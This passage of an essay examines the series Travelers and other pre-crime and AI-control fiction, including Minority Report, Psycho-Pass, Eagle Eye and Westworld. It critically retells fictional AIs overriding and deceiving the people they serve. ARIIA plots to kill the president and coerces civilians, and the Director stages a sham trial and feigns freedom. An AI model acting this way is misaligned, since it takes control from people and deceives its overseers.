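Early in the first season, Philip is tired of knowing about deaths he is not allowed to prevent. He writes the victims' names and coordinates on a wall, then invents an order from the Director to rescue Aleksander Andrieko, a kidnapped Romanian boy whose captors are about to murder him. When MacLaren finds the boy and speaks to him, the Director replies through Aleksander that the team is off mission and must leave. MacLaren is willing to abandon Aleksander, but Philip draws his gun and refuses. In the fight that follows, the kidnappers die and Philip is wounded.

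MacLaren tells Aleksander to lie about what happened and never checks on him again. The boy's mother dies, and he moves from one bad foster home to the next. He skips school and steals peanut butter because he is hungry. Two seasons later, in "Protocol 3", the Director orders Philip to kill Aleksander by three that afternoon. Philip knows from his updates what terrible things the boy will grow up to do. Philip takes an overdose of heroin and Marcy barely saves him, so MacLaren and Trevor take over the mission.

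They collect the boy at about eleven o'clock and have hours to fill. MacLaren punches a diner owner who refuses to serve him. Aleksander then takes MacLaren into the woods, cooks him a rabbit and asks to bury a coyote caught in one of his traps. At three, Aleksander is kneeling at the grave with his back to MacLaren, who aims a gun at him. The boy stands up and says, "Traveler 3468, mission abort."

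MacLaren has Marcy erase his memory of the day, but he pieces it together and is horrified that he would have gone through with killing Aleksander. The team assumes Aleksander's future changed because somebody had finally stood up for him. If so, the forecast used to justify killing him was out of date within four hours, and nobody had known beforehand how little it would take to change his future.

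A reader of Metawitches' recap suggests instead that the Director may have set the late deadline to give Aleksander those hours and see whether his future could change. If so, it may have saved him on purpose, but it made MacLaren believe he had to murder a child. The Director gives no reason, so the team can't tell which explanation is right.

Aleksander goes to a new home, where his foster mother speaks Romanian. Philip asks why the Director didn't send them to arrange this in the first place. Trevor says that perhaps it did, that nobody could follow the billions of possibilities it has to consider, and that "you can't argue with the results." But the results don't answer Philip's question, because a suitable home existed and finding it earlier might have spared Aleksander years of abuse and made an order to kill him unnecessary.

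### Do hosts lose anything?

Wright's claim that the hosts "did actually die" is most convincing when a host has only seconds to live and no chance of rescue. But in most cases, the traveler survives by doing something the host could have done if warned. The Director could have had a child tell Philip's host to put down the syringe. He would then have kept the rest of his life, which overwriting takes from him. Overwriting should be compared with what the Director could have done to help him, as well as with doing nothing.

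Critics at Large asks whether the Director uses dying hosts for technical or moral reasons. The technology doesn't require them. Trevor saves his school counselor, Grace, from the accident that was supposed to kill her, and a traveler overwrites her anyway. The travelers treat taking an unauthorized host as a crime and put the new Grace on trial for it. The rule that hosts must be about to die also has a practical purpose, since replacing them should disturb history less. But their bodies live on, and McCormack told Den of Geek that the hosts' survival is already "messing with time" and creates relationships that would never have existed. Saving the original people would have had much the same effect, so the rule protects history less than it seems to.

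Several hosts were not clearly doomed. By the time the Director takes MacLaren, the other four travelers have already killed the murderer he was chasing, so he might well have survived. The original Bishop was supposed to die in a plane crash, but a protective field provided by travelers saves him and Kat, who wasn't supposed to be on the plane. The team revives them both, and then the Director overwrites Bishop. He would have died without the travelers' help, but that didn't give the Director a right to his body.

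The logging trucker has an even stronger complaint. He was not dying in the earlier attempts, and the guard shoots him only because he blocks the road during a chase that the Director caused. The rescue thus created the danger that made him available as a host. Gleason clearly did not consent, since he would rather have shot himself than be used.

A defender can reply that the Director is trying to save humanity and has few other ways to get help in the past. Taking hours or even years of life from a few people may be justified if it lets billions live. This is a serious argument, but a defender who makes it accepts that the hosts are harmed. It also depends on the plan working, which "Helios 685" gives reason to doubt.

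The hosts' families also lose the chance to mourn and decide how to go on, because they don't know that anyone has died. In "17 Minutes", Kat waits for her husband to remember their tenth wedding anniversary, when the man she married has been dead for some time. In the travelers' favor, a But Why Tho? review says that the hosts would have died anyway and that the travelers also saved the hosts' relatives from a deadly flu. Carly's baby may even be better off with a traveler who loves him than alone with his violent father.

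The travelers also erase some of Kat's memories. After the plane crash, Marcy erases Kat's memory of that day and the day before, and arranges her home to look as if Kat had drunk too much. Kat later learns what MacLaren is, and the travelers erase that memory too. When she becomes suspicious, MacLaren tells her that she chose the treatment to recover from a trauma. Near the end of the series, she throws him out, saying that he is no longer the man she first met.

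## Revolt against the Director and the failure of its plan

Kat can throw out the man who took her husband's place, but she has no way to object to the Director, which sent him. People in the present never gave the Director authority over them, and the travelers didn't choose it either. MacLaren says it has run "every facet of our lives" since long before he was born. It picks historians like Philip in infancy and makes every decision for them. The other travelers volunteered, but they grew up in shelters where nearly everyone believed in the Grand Plan, the Director's program for repairing history.

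The Director's best-placed defender is Traveler 0027, a programmer who helped write it. She arrives in the body of Trevor's school counselor, Grace, and uses her name. She argues that people "make decisions based on greed, desire, hate." Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Analysis and Speculation* answers that they also act out of love and generosity. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles who should be in charge. The analysis also objects that the Director treats its own travelers as disposable.

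According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3* (2019), Grace is the only character who regards people and the Director as equal partners, with people making the hard moral decisions. "The Director needs programmers, people to collaborate," she says. But only a handful of unelected programmers could ever work with it this way.

### The survivors of Shelter 41

In the history that MacLaren's team remembers, the weight of the ice crushed Shelter 41 when Philip was a child, and thousands of people died. Near the end of the first season, Grace and another programmer, Ellis, report that the shelter is still standing. While carrying out the Director's plan, the travelers changed something in the present that saved the shelter, and its residents founded the Faction, which opposes the Director. The Faction wants human beings to govern their own destiny, according to Gizmodo's *Travelers Reminds Us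 to Never Trust Anybody Who Shows Up*.

The Faction's case, which the team hears only secondhand, is reasonable. Preventing the asteroid impact did not save the future, and Philip says the Grand Plan has only made things worse. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 12* (2017) records Carly asking, "How do we know they're not right?" Marcy has already said that this kind of division is what got humanity into trouble. Her point is a reason to want people to agree, but they could just as well agree to govern themselves.

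The Faction's methods are harder to defend. It was responsible for the kidnapping and interrogation in "Room 101", which Grace says were meant to test the team's loyalty and stop a mission.

### Grace resets the Director

Grace can correct the Director, but she does it in secret and in a way that harms Marcy. Grace was in charge of choosing hosts from their social media profiles, and she regrets missing the brain damage that is now killing Marcy. She offers to reload Marcy's mind from a copy made before Marcy came to the present. The procedure would erase everything Marcy has experienced since then, including her love for David, her social worker. Marcy is still undecided when her condition becomes critical and the transfer goes ahead.

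Grace has hidden a command in it. She uses a back door that Ellis wrote to reset the Director because she believes the Faction is about to corrupt it. She expects the team to thank her, but Marcy, who no longer recognizes David, tells her, "You mean you used me."

Finch worried that anyone who found a back door to the Machine could use it, and the Director has the same problem. Grace protects the Director with the same code the Faction needs to take it over, and a copy stays in Marcy's head. The reset also takes the Director offline for a while, and the Faction uses that time to send many of its own people to the present. Grace says the Faction would have won outright without the reset. She may be right, but she consulted no one who could have questioned her evidence.

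With the Director offline, orders become unreliable. Carly and Boyd, a police officer who leads another team, are each instructed to kill MacLaren. He survives because both trust their own judgment and refuse, even though the orders may have come from the Director.

### Two billion deaths

In the second season, the Faction tries to save the future by killing two billion people with a virus made from the formula it altered. The original outbreak would have killed about 70,000. The Director makes many smaller changes and keeps adjusting them, whereas the Faction wants one enormous change that nobody could reverse.

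Jenny, a traveler who was supposed to help Philip with his addiction, turns out to belong to the Faction. In Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 6* (2017), she gives the team several arguments:

- The deaths will save everyone else. Philip replies that he can't make that bargain.
- People should ignore the protocols and do what is right, as Philip did when he rescued Aleksander. Philip says that mass murder is very different.
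- People in the twenty-first century don't matter because they are all dead in her time. By the same reasoning, Philip could say that nobody in Shelter 41 matters because none of them has been born.
- The Director's followers are opportunists who take people's bodies just before they die. This is her reply to MacLaren, who has said that the Faction is different because it overwrites innocent people.

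MacLaren's distinction is weaker than it sounds. He was at the laboratory when the Director overwrote Major Gleason's soldiers, who were in no danger from Gleason until it did. The distinction also doesn't answer Jenny, who had prompted it by pointing out that the travelers helped build the device that brought the Faction's people to the present, because they will do anything they think the Director has ordered.

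The series makes the Faction monstrous but doesn't refute its main claim, that people should govern themselves. That belief doesn't require releasing a virus, and the plan contradicts it, since the two billion victims get no say. A peaceful group that wanted to switch off the Director and hold elections would have been much harder to dismiss. The third season treats the Faction's view a little more fairly. Kyle, a historian who has spent his life memorizing deaths he isn't allowed to prevent, joins the Faction and grows more sympathetic when it uses his knowledge to save someone. MacLaren's team kills him while rescuing the other historians.

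The virus does support the narrower argument that human rulers with the Director's technology could behave worse than the Director. This is a good reason to keep the technology away from the Faction, but it doesn't show that the Director should have it.

By this time, the Faction has shut down the reactor that powers the Director, showing that whoever controls its electricity can switch it off. The team hides a power source in the Canadian mines where the shelters will be built, and the Director's supporters dig it up centuries later. It powers the Director for three seconds, long enough for it to take back the reactor, design a cure and, according to a newly arrived traveler, win the war. The cure saves a vast number of lives, but the Director's victory also ends the revolt for anyone in Shelter 41 who wanted self-government and had nothing to do with the virus.

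### A trial with a hidden purpose

In "Traveler 0027", the Director puts Grace on trial in a church for conspiring against it and interrupting the Grand Plan. Three programmers arrive as judges, in the bodies of captured Faction members. Grace had stopped all transfers for four hours while she waited for the counselor's body to become available, so travelers could not arrive in time to prevent a train derailment in Germany and a terrorist attack in England. Marcy testifies that refusing treatment "would have been my choice to make." Grace replies that life is precious, "and so are skilled operatives in the field."

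MacLaren explains that he could not have suspected her of working for the Faction because Protocol 2 had kept him from knowing the Faction existed. Grace, who wrote that rule, defends it by saying that if travelers knew how their work was changing the future, fear for the people they had left behind would keep them from finishing their missions. This is a more troubling reason for secrecy than the risk of capture, because it means hiding from the travelers the harm they might be doing.

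The judges find Grace guilty and send her to a glass booth, where the Director speaks to her through a series of patients in hospital beds. MetaFilter describes their lines as dying people's last words. The Director tells her that one of four programmers is a traitor and that there is a negligible chance it is her. Meanwhile, one of the judges, Traveler 0029, offers to restore Marcy's memories to get the back door out of her head. The team catches him. The Director thanks Grace for saving its life and then has the traitor overwritten.

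The trap works, and it may have prevented another attack. But to set it, the Director puts Grace on trial, though it believes she is innocent, before a panel that it suspects includes the culprit. Grace cries when she realizes that it has humiliated her in public. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 8* (2018) criticizes the Director for clearing her only in private, so the others may go on blaming her. Traveler 0029 gets no trial. The Director stages Grace's trial to keep its power, much as Greer staged a bombing to bring Samaritan to power.

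The trial also leaves real questions unanswered. Grace did use Marcy without her consent, and people died during the four hours. Once the Director has its traitor, it decides Grace has suffered enough, and Marcy's complaint goes no further.

### Ways to refuse

Travelers who refuse the Director usually die. Aaron Donner arrives in the body of a suicide bomber and fails to stop the bomb. He then tries to reveal the program to the authorities, but everyone at his hearing turns out to be a traveler. They convict him of treason and overwrite him, and his replacement has to serve the bomber's prison sentence.

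Traveler 001 resists the Director more successfully, by disappearing. He was the first person the Director sent back, as a test, and his orders were to reach an office in the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, report his arrival and die when the tower fell. His mind arrives in the wrong man, Vincent Ingram, and the computer he needs doesn't work. He leaves the building and survives. Years later, as Brad Wright explains in The Televixen's *Brad Wright Talks Travelers Season 2 Finale Reveals*, he moves his mind into his therapist's body and lets the Director take the body he left.

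A man who volunteered to die and then changed his mind is easy to sympathize with. He also says that the Director killed his wife by speaking through her. But in hiding he becomes a torturer, and his experiments on a nurse cause the brain damage that later endangers the traveler who becomes Marcy. The Director has no procedure for a volunteer who wants to withdraw, and its plan suffers badly as a result.

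Trevor's case is stranger because he is willing to give up his body. He is hundreds of years old, and his many transfers have given him temporal aphasia, which leaves him frozen for long periods. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 7* (2018), he and the Director agree that another traveler may have his body when his mind is gone, and they set a time about 36 hours away. Grace won't accept this. During one of his episodes, she and the team turn off the lights and cameras so that the Director can't find him, and give him a treatment based on plans he once made for his dying wife.

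Trevor wakes up angry. He consented more clearly than almost anyone else in the series, but his friends overruled him for his own good, as Grace did with Marcy. When the power comes back, the Director lets him live, perhaps out of mercy or perhaps because it has concluded that a working engineer is more useful than a spare body.

His friends' method works because the Director needs records. Trevor had tried something similar to save the original counselor by taking her deep into the woods, but she got back to her car and made a phone call, which was enough for a traveler to take her over. The only dependable protection is to leave no trace, which few people in the present could manage even if they knew they had to.

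### The Director as a god

Stevenson, the head of the FBI, believed he was speaking to God when he made his bargain over his dying daughter. When the Director holds him to the bargain, it speaks through another dying woman, the mother of an agent named Joanne Yates. It says he made his bargain "not with his god, but with me." The reviewer for Mind Matters, whose publisher defends the idea that humans are exceptional, takes the scene to mean that "AI is god and always has been" and regards it as worship.

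The message seems closer to impersonation, since the Director let a desperate father think he was praying and corrected him only when it wanted something in return. The father's gratitude doesn't last. By the end of the series, he is using a jamming device to hide an FBI office from the Director, and he refuses to shake MacLaren's hand.

Still, the series encourages religious readings. One episode is called "Ave Machina", and after the Director's last words to Grace, the camera shows a cross behind her. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* (2019) compares the Director's final silence to a change from the Old Testament God, who constantly intervenes, to a modern one who only watches. Grace, who misses her long conversations with the Director, treats it more like an old friend. Her view fits the facts better, because she knows that people wrote it and that it makes mistakes. Someone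 who thinks of it as a god has less reason to look for its mistakes.

### Protocol Omega

Near the end of the third season, the Faction uses nuclear bombs to destroy the travelers' archives in London, Shanghai and Moscow. David disarms a fourth bomb in the United States and receives a fatal dose of radiation. Marcy waits for the Director to send help, but it only speaks through David as he dies, to announce Protocol Omega, which means it has stopped intervening in this timeline and the travelers may live as they like.

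Trevor calmly guesses that the Director has abandoned millions of timelines. MacLaren wants to continue the mission. When Boyd objects that inventing their own missions would make them no different from the Faction, MacLaren returns to their last order, which was to find Traveler 001. He has no idea what to do with his freedom and even follows directions from a girl who is only pretending to be a messenger.

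He does try something new by telling the leaders of Russia and China about the travelers and the future, over a video link from the FBI office. It is the most open attempt at cooperation in the series, and the leaders are working out a deal to share technology when the Faction overwrites them. Both countries then launch their missiles. Meanwhile, Traveler 001 has kidnapped Marcy to get the back door, and she shoots herself to keep it from him. He uploads himself to the internet to wait for the Director's time. Den of Geek's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* notes the irony that the Faction would end up under a leader as dictatorial and artificial as the one it hated.

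With the missiles on their way, Philip sees a way out. The rule against arriving before the latest traveler applies to jumps of 431 years, but Grace says a jump of twenty years is safe. MacLaren volunteers to send his mind back to August 18, 2001, the day his host met Kat. He admits this will end the real MacLaren's life 17 years early. Wright's defense that the hosts were dying anyway does not apply here, because the host was then a healthy young man on a beach.

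Before he goes, he tells Yates there is still hope. She replies, "You people didn't stop the collapse of civilization. If anything, you sped it up."

In 2001, MacLaren encourages Kat to give her fiancé another chance and walks away. He gives a scientist an envelope marked "Helios", the name of the asteroid. On the morning of September 11, he emails the Director from the World Trade Center: "Traveler program will fail. Do not send 001." A screen then shows that version one of the program has failed and version two has begun.

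### Trying again

Grace believes the Director planned this. The night before, it had loaded the program they needed onto a computer in the laboratory, and she says it kept silent because it knew they would think of using it. If she is right, Protocol Omega was another deception like her trial, because the Director told its followers they were free while relying on them to do what it wanted. But Grace had also been sure it would stop Traveler 001, and it didn't.

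The Director deserves some credit for recording a failure. Samaritan removes people who find fault with it, whereas the Director accepts a human's word that its program doesn't work. But the Director also judges what went wrong and decides that the remedy is to run the program again, when MacLaren's email could just as well have been a reason to stop.

The people affected by the restart have no say in it. Pajiba's *Travelers Season 3 Ending Explained* concludes that nothing in the three seasons ever happened, in which case the restart replaces everyone's life since 2001. If Trevor is right that abandoned timelines continue, the restart leaves billions of people in a nuclear war. Den of Geek reports that some fans prefer a third explanation, in which version one was only a simulation. That would be kinder, but travelers would still be about to arrive in the real world without the consent of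 the people there.

The Director could have consulted the people in the shelters, even if, as a defender could say, it can't consult people who lived four centuries earlier. It also could have spoken openly to governments in the present, as MacLaren did for a few hours. His envelope, a modest example of the alternative, gives a scientist 17 years to prepare for the asteroid and leaves the work to her, without antimatter or a busload of new hosts.

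Wright had something similar in mind for the characters. In 2016 he told TV Show Patrol that the series is really about how "we have to save ourselves." He told fans in The Companion's *Brad Wright on Amazon's New Stargate* (2022) that in version two MacLaren would probably have kept the original Trevor from dying in his fight, got the original Philip off heroin and introduced the original Carly to the FBI. The Director took all three people's bodies the first time. In version two they would have kept their lives, but wouldn't have known why an FBI agent was so interested in them.

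## Pre-crime and hidden control in other films and series

MacLaren's second chance in *Travelers* is unusual because he would use his knowledge of the future to help the people it concerns. In most screen stories about forecasts, the authorities use them against people. They arrest or kill a man for something he hasn't done yet, or quietly arrange his life so that he can't do it. This section also reveals the endings of these stories.

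### Three forecasters in a pool

In Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), set in Washington in 2054, the forecasters are three humans known as precogs, who have visions of murders that are about to happen. A police department called Precrime keeps them drugged in a pool and records what they see. The names of the victim and the killer come out engraved on wooden balls, and detectives search the images for clues to the location. They fly there, arrest the future killer and put him into a coma for an indefinite term. After six years, planned murders have almost vanished from the city, but the precogs still foresee killings in sudden anger, which leave the police little time to act.

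Precrime is a public program, and a vote is approaching on whether to extend it to the whole country. Voters don't know about its doubtful cases. Sometimes one precog sees a different future from the other two, and Precrime destroys this dissenting vision, called a minority report, so that the precogs will seem infallible. Technicians also delete "echoes", visions that seem to repeat earlier ones.

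Lamar Burgess (Max von Sydow), the director of Precrime, used this habit to get away with murder. Anne Lively wanted to take back her daughter Agatha, the strongest of the precogs, without whom the program could not work. Burgess hired a man to drown Lively, and Precrime arrested him before he could do it. After the officers left, Burgess drowned her in the same way, and the technicians mistook the vision of the second crime for an echo of the first.

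John Anderton (Tom Cruise), who leads the detectives, starts asking about Lively. Soon afterward, the precogs see him shoot Leo Crow, a man he has never heard of. He goes on the run and kidnaps Agatha to look for a minority report that might clear him, but there isn't one. In Crow's hotel room, he finds photographs suggesting that Crow took Anderton's missing son. Anderton nearly shoots Crow, then decides to arrest him. Crow admits that the photographs are fake and that his family will get paid only if he dies. When Anderton still refuses to kill him, Crow uses Anderton's gun to kill himself.

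At a banquet to celebrate the program's national launch, Anderton exposes the Lively murder in front of the guests, and the precogs foresee Burgess killing Anderton. Burgess can either shoot him, which would prove the precogs right but send Burgess to prison, or spare him, which would prove them wrong and end Burgess's life's work. He shoots himself instead. The government closes Precrime and pardons its prisoners, and the precogs retire to a cottage full of books.

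Minority reports matter less to this ending than the title suggests, because Anderton never finds one of his own. They play a larger part in Philip K. Dick's 1956 story, on which Spielberg loosely based the film. In the story, the precogs produce three reports in sequence, and each takes account of the one before. In the first, Anderton kills a general who is trying to discredit Precrime. In the second, he has read the first report and decides not to kill him. In the third, he has realized that sparing the general would lead to a military coup, so he kills him after all. The computer counts the first and third reports as a majority, although they agree only on the killing. A forecast that people can read about themselves also has to predict how they will react to it.

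Wood, in *The Pitfalls of Predictive Policing in the Minority Report*, objects that nobody in Washington has consented to the retinal scanners and constant surveillance. The coming vote is a weak answer to this objection because Burgess has hidden facts voters need to judge the program. The precogs have even less say. Wood points out that the police use their pain as data and that Anderton refers to them almost as if they were computer parts. The program protects the city by holding the three precogs captive, and Burgess killed the mother of one to keep her daughter in the program.

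### What a prevented murder can prove

Danny Witwer (Colin Farrell), who is auditing Precrime for the Justice Department, objects that it arrests people who have broken no law. Anderton rolls a wooden ball toward him, and Witwer catches it, explaining that it was going to fall. Anderton replies that it didn't fall, and that catching it doesn't change the fact that it was going to.

In *Minority Report*, Witwer catches a ball that Anderton has rolled towards him, and says he caught it because it was going to fall. Anderton replies that preventing the fall doesn't change the fact that it was going to happen. This is a good answer to the objection that a prevented event was never really going to happen, but it doesn't show how Anderton can know that a murder was going to happen. Witwer can be sure about the ball because he has seen plenty of uncaught balls fall. Precrime tries to stop every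 murder it foresees, so it has hardly any cases that show whether a predicted murder happens when nobody intervenes.

A forecast of murder is a claim about what will happen if nobody interferes, so once the police interfere, nobody can find out whether it was true. As in Dana's case, the files look the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. Unlike the police, though, the operators who hid her job application left her former boyfriend free.

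Citywide figures help a little in estimating how many prisoners would have killed someone. Suppose a city has 150 murders a year, each with one killer and one victim. It starts a program like Precrime, which makes 400 arrests a year, and the murders stop. If people's intentions haven't changed, about 150 of the prisoners would have killed somebody and the other 250 would not, but nothing in their files distinguishes the two groups. Intentions probably have changed, though, because people who expect the police to catch them will give up planning murders. If the program deters 100 murders in this way, only about 50 of the arrests could have prevented one, and the other 350 prisoners would not have killed anyone, even though the city no longer has any murders.

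The film tests the precogs directly only when the police fail to stop what they forecast, which happens three times. The vision of Lively's real murder, which the technicians had dismissed as an echo, came true. The precogs correctly foresee Crow's death and roughly how it happens, but they are wrong that Anderton will murder him. They also foresee Burgess killing Anderton at the banquet, but Burgess kills himself instead. Three cases are too few to show how accurate the visions usually are. But in the two that went wrong, the supposed killer knew what the precogs had seen, which suggests that some of the prisoners might have changed their minds if somebody had told them first.

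Wood cites the legal scholars Salvi and Nigri, who argue that this kind of policing treats a possible future act as an undeniable fact, when it is only a statistical probability. Wood also thinks the film's first arrest, of Howard Marks, punishes a thought rather than an act, but that case is less clear. Marks has found his wife in bed with another man and is standing over them with scissors when the police burst in. An ordinary court could try him for attempted murder, with the officers as witnesses. The injustice is that he never gets a trial, where he could argue that he would have dropped the scissors.

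In *Mercy*, a thriller from January 2026, an AI rules on crimes that have already happened instead of predicting future ones. In the Los Angeles of 2029, the AI judge Maddox (Rebecca Ferguson) tries people accused of violent crimes, using the data on everybody's phones and cameras. Detective Chris Raven (Chris Pratt) wakes up strapped to a chair, charged with murdering his wife. Maddox puts the probability of his guilt at 97.5 percent, and he has 90 minutes to bring it down to 92 percent or the chair will kill him. Even if such scores are perfectly accurate, one in 40 defendants with a score of 97.5 percent is innocent, as is one in 12 or 13 with a score of 92 percent.

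Raven survives because his wife has actually been killed, so there is a killer to find, and he uses Maddox's access to the city's cameras to find him. Howard Marks could not have cleared himself this way, because no one had committed the murder he was accused of planning. *Mercy* resembles *Minority Report* more closely in its cover-up. Raven's partner hid evidence that would have cleared the first man the court executed, because she wanted the first verdict to prove that the system worked. Burgess protected Precrime's reputation for much the same reason.

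### Guarding the victim instead

The precogs name the victims as well as the killers, so Precrime could protect the victims. It had Sarah Marks's name before her husband got home, and a phone call telling her to leave the house might have saved her as surely as sending in a squad of officers. Howard Marks would have found the bedroom empty. He might still have been dangerous the next day, but the police would have had a day to talk to him.

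| Response | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | What anyone learns about the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the forecast offender | This person can't kill, but somebody else still can. | An innocent person loses their freedom. | Almost nothing |
| Warn the forecast offender | The person may give up the plan or hide it better. | The person is frightened and probably angry. | Very little |
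| Warn the forecast victim | The victim can leave or get help. | The victim is afraid of someone harmless. | Something, if the attacker turns up anyway |
| Guard the forecast victim | The guards can stop any attacker. | The guards waste their time, and the victim loses some privacy. | A good deal, if the attacker doesn't know about the guards |

Anne Lively's death is the best argument for guarding the victim. Precrime arrested the man in the vision, assumed the danger was over and left her alone by the lake with the man who then killed her. She would probably have survived if an officer had driven her home. Detaining a suspect protects the victim only from that suspect, and the forecast may be incomplete.

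Guarding the predicted victim also preserves evidence of whether the forecast was right, which detaining the suspect destroys. If a man turns up with a gun, the police can arrest him for what he has done, and a jury can hear the evidence. If nobody comes, the forecast may have been wrong, but no one has been kept in a coma for years because of it. This works best when the guards stay out of sight, since a visible guard may scare off a real killer and leave the police unsure again. That is one of the better arguments for protecting people secretly. Reese does roughly this when he follows a number, although he sometimes has to follow the killer too.

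The method has limits. Guards are expensive and can arrive too late, and a determined killer may shoot them first or wait until they leave. A terrorist with a bomb has no single victim to guard. A frightened victim may also attack the supposed killer, which would turn a false forecast into a real crime. For a bomb, or an attack minutes away, the only sensible choice may be to hold the suspect for a few hours, which is still very different from holding him for life without a trial.

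### The Sibyl System

*Psycho-Pass*, a Japanese animated series that began in 2012, is set a century later in a country where the police can act against people without waiting for a specific crime. Public scanners read everybody's mental state, and the Sibyl System uses the readings to calculate each person's Crime Coefficient. Anyone who scores above 100 is classed as a latent criminal, whom the police may detain for treatment. Police guns, called Dominators, fire only when Sibyl approves the target, and they switch to a lethal setting for scores above 300.

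In the first episode, a man kidnaps and assaults a woman, and her terror raises her own score until the police are authorized to kill her. Pointing a Dominator at her can only raise it further. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first case, stops a colleague from shooting and talks to the woman gently until her score falls. Sibyl had measured the woman's distress correctly but misclassified a frightened victim as a threat.

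The opposite mistake, failing to flag a dangerous person, is worse. Shogo Makishima has murdered or helped to murder many people, but his score stays low because killing doesn't trouble him. When he holds Tsunemori's friend at knifepoint, Tsunemori's Dominator won't fire. He cuts the friend's throat in front of her while the gun still rates him as no threat. A police officer with no forecast would have recognised the danger and could have shot him with an ordinary pistol.

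Trapero-Llobera notes that Sibyl differs from the Machine because people in *Psycho-Pass* know it rules them. Sibyl also decides which jobs people are fit for, and most of them seem content because the streets are safe. They believe Sibyl is an impartial computer, but it is a network of human brains taken from people who, like Makishima, can commit crimes without raising their scores. Sibyl invites Makishima to join the network, and he refuses.

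A hacker and Shusei Kagari, a police enforcer, find the brains, and Sibyl has both killed before they can tell anyone. Sibyl had classified Kagari as a latent criminal in early childhood, so he never had a chance to show that it was wrong about him. Later, Sibyl tells Tsunemori the truth because it needs her help to capture Makishima alive. She is disgusted, but keeps the secret because she thinks the country would collapse without Sibyl. She uses what she knows to bargain for the life of Shinya Kogami, a colleague Sibyl wants her to execute.

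Tsunemori may be right about the collapse, but Sibyl helped make it likely by teaching people to depend on a number for their safety and careers. Her silence also keeps anyone else from looking for a gradual way out. The second season offers a little hope, because Sibyl has to measure its own score as a group and destroys some of its brains to lower it. This is a real correction, but Sibyl corrects itself in secret, and the public goes on trusting a computer that doesn't exist.

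### Project Insight and ARIIA

In *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), the spy agency S.H.I.E.L.D. is about to launch Project Insight, a program to kill people predicted to become threats. Satellites will guide three flying aircraft carriers, which will shoot the targets from the air. Nick Fury, the agency's director, helped build the project and thinks it will stop attacks before they happen. Steve Rogers (Captain America) tells him that punishment is supposed to come after the crime.

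Rogers then discovers that Hydra, a fascist organization he fought in the Second World War, has secretly grown up inside S.H.I.E.L.D. and is writing the list. One of its scientists, Arnim Zola, has written an algorithm that reads bank records, medical histories, emails and school test results to predict who will stand in Hydra's way. The targets include a television presenter in Cairo and a high-school student in Iowa. Alexander Pierce (Robert Redford), Hydra's leader in the agency, says that he can bring order to seven billion people by sacrificing 20 million (about one person in 350).

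Shooting these people would make the forecasts even harder to check than detaining them, because they could never show what they would have done. The Precrime prisoners at least woke up when the program ended.

Exposing the plan works well here because it happens before the launch. Rogers tells the staff over the loudspeakers what the carriers are for, and a frightened technician refuses to launch them even with a gun to his head. Hydra's people launch them anyway, so Rogers and his friends have to replace the control chips to make the carriers destroy one another. Natasha Romanoff publishes S.H.I.E.L.D.'s secret files, including those about her own past, and the agency collapses.

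The discovery of Hydra makes the film's moral question easier than it was in Fury's briefing, because almost nobody would defend a list written by fascists. But Rogers objected when he still believed that decent people were in charge, and his objection would apply to their list too. Fury trusted the project because he thought his own side would choose the targets, but the carriers would also have fired on targets chosen by Hydra.

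ARIIA, the AI in *Eagle Eye* (2008), turns against the people who built it. It collects intelligence for the Pentagon, and few people outside the building know about it. It advises the government to call off a military strike in Balochistan, but the government goes ahead, and Americans die in revenge attacks. ARIIA concludes that the country's leaders will cause more bloodshed unless it removes them. It plans to blow up the president and his successors at the State of the Union address, sparing only the defense secretary, George Callister, who had agreed with its advice.

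ARIIA can't act physically, so it forces strangers to help. A woman's voice on the phone tells Rachel Holloman (Michelle Monaghan) that her son will die unless she obeys. Jerry Shaw (Shia LaBeouf) finds his apartment full of bomb-making materials just before the FBI arrives. His twin brother, Ethan, an Air Force officer who worked with ARIIA, had blocked its plan with a lock that opens to his face and voice. ARIIA had Ethan killed in a car crash and now needs Jerry to pass for him. Other helpers each do a small job, such as cutting a crystal for a necklace or altering a child's trumpet. They don't know that the crystal is an explosive and that a note from the trumpet will set it off.

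ARIIA says the Constitution allows it to recruit civilians for national defense, and it quotes the Declaration of Independence on the people's right to abolish a destructive government. But that right belongs to the people, and ARIIA hasn't asked any of them. They could vote the president out, and Congress could impeach him. ARIIA's case sounds better than it is because it was right about the strike. Being right once doesn't entitle it to kill those who ignored its advice, or to forecast everything else they will do.

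Zoe Perez, an Air Force investigator, finds a recording that Ethan had hidden in ARIIA's chamber. She helps destroy ARIIA while Jerry fires a gun into the air at the Capitol to stop the concert. Callister, whom ARIIA had wanted as president, advises the government not to build another. Exposure ends the program, but officials accept what Ethan already knew only after a death and a near-massacre.

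Spielberg had the idea for *Eagle Eye* after reading Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), in which a computer named Multivac forecasts crimes for the whole planet. Officials put a man under house arrest to prevent a predicted crime, but the forecast gets worse. His teenage son asks Multivac how to help him, and Multivac tells the boy how to destroy it, because it is tired of everybody's troubles and wants to die. The boy went to Multivac because of the arrest, so the officials' response to the forecast nearly caused the crime.

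### Rehoboam

Jonathan Nolan returned to the subject in *Westworld*, which he created with Lisa Joy. The third season (2020) introduces Rehoboam, an AI that forecasts nearly everyone's life and then steers it. A nuclear explosion destroyed Paris when Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel) and his brother were children, and they later built Rehoboam. Serac believes humanity will wipe itself out unless someone plans its future. Incite, the company that runs Rehoboam, is well known, but ordinary people don't know that it has forecasts of their lives, or that employers and officials act on those forecasts.

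Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul), a former soldier who works in construction, keeps failing to get a better job. Dolores, an android who has escaped from a theme park, shows him that Rehoboam is the cause. Because it predicts that he will kill himself within about a dozen years, it rates him as a poor investment, keeps him out of good jobs and discourages him from marrying or having children. Caleb sees that having no prospects and no family is likely to make the prediction come true.

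Nobody can confirm a Precrime forecast because Precrime prevents the event, whereas Rehoboam's forecast may seem accurate because the system helps to cause the event. If Caleb died as predicted, the analysts would count the prediction as a success. To check it fairly, Incite would have to give decent jobs to some of the people it had written off and see how many of them lived.

Serac is harsher with people whom Rehoboam can't predict. He calls them outliers, sends them to a secret center for reconditioning and keeps those who don't respond, including his own brother, in suspended animation. Caleb learns that he was an outlier, too, and that the treatment altered his memories. It also made him more predictable, so Rehoboam's predictions became more accurate even though its model of people hadn't improved.

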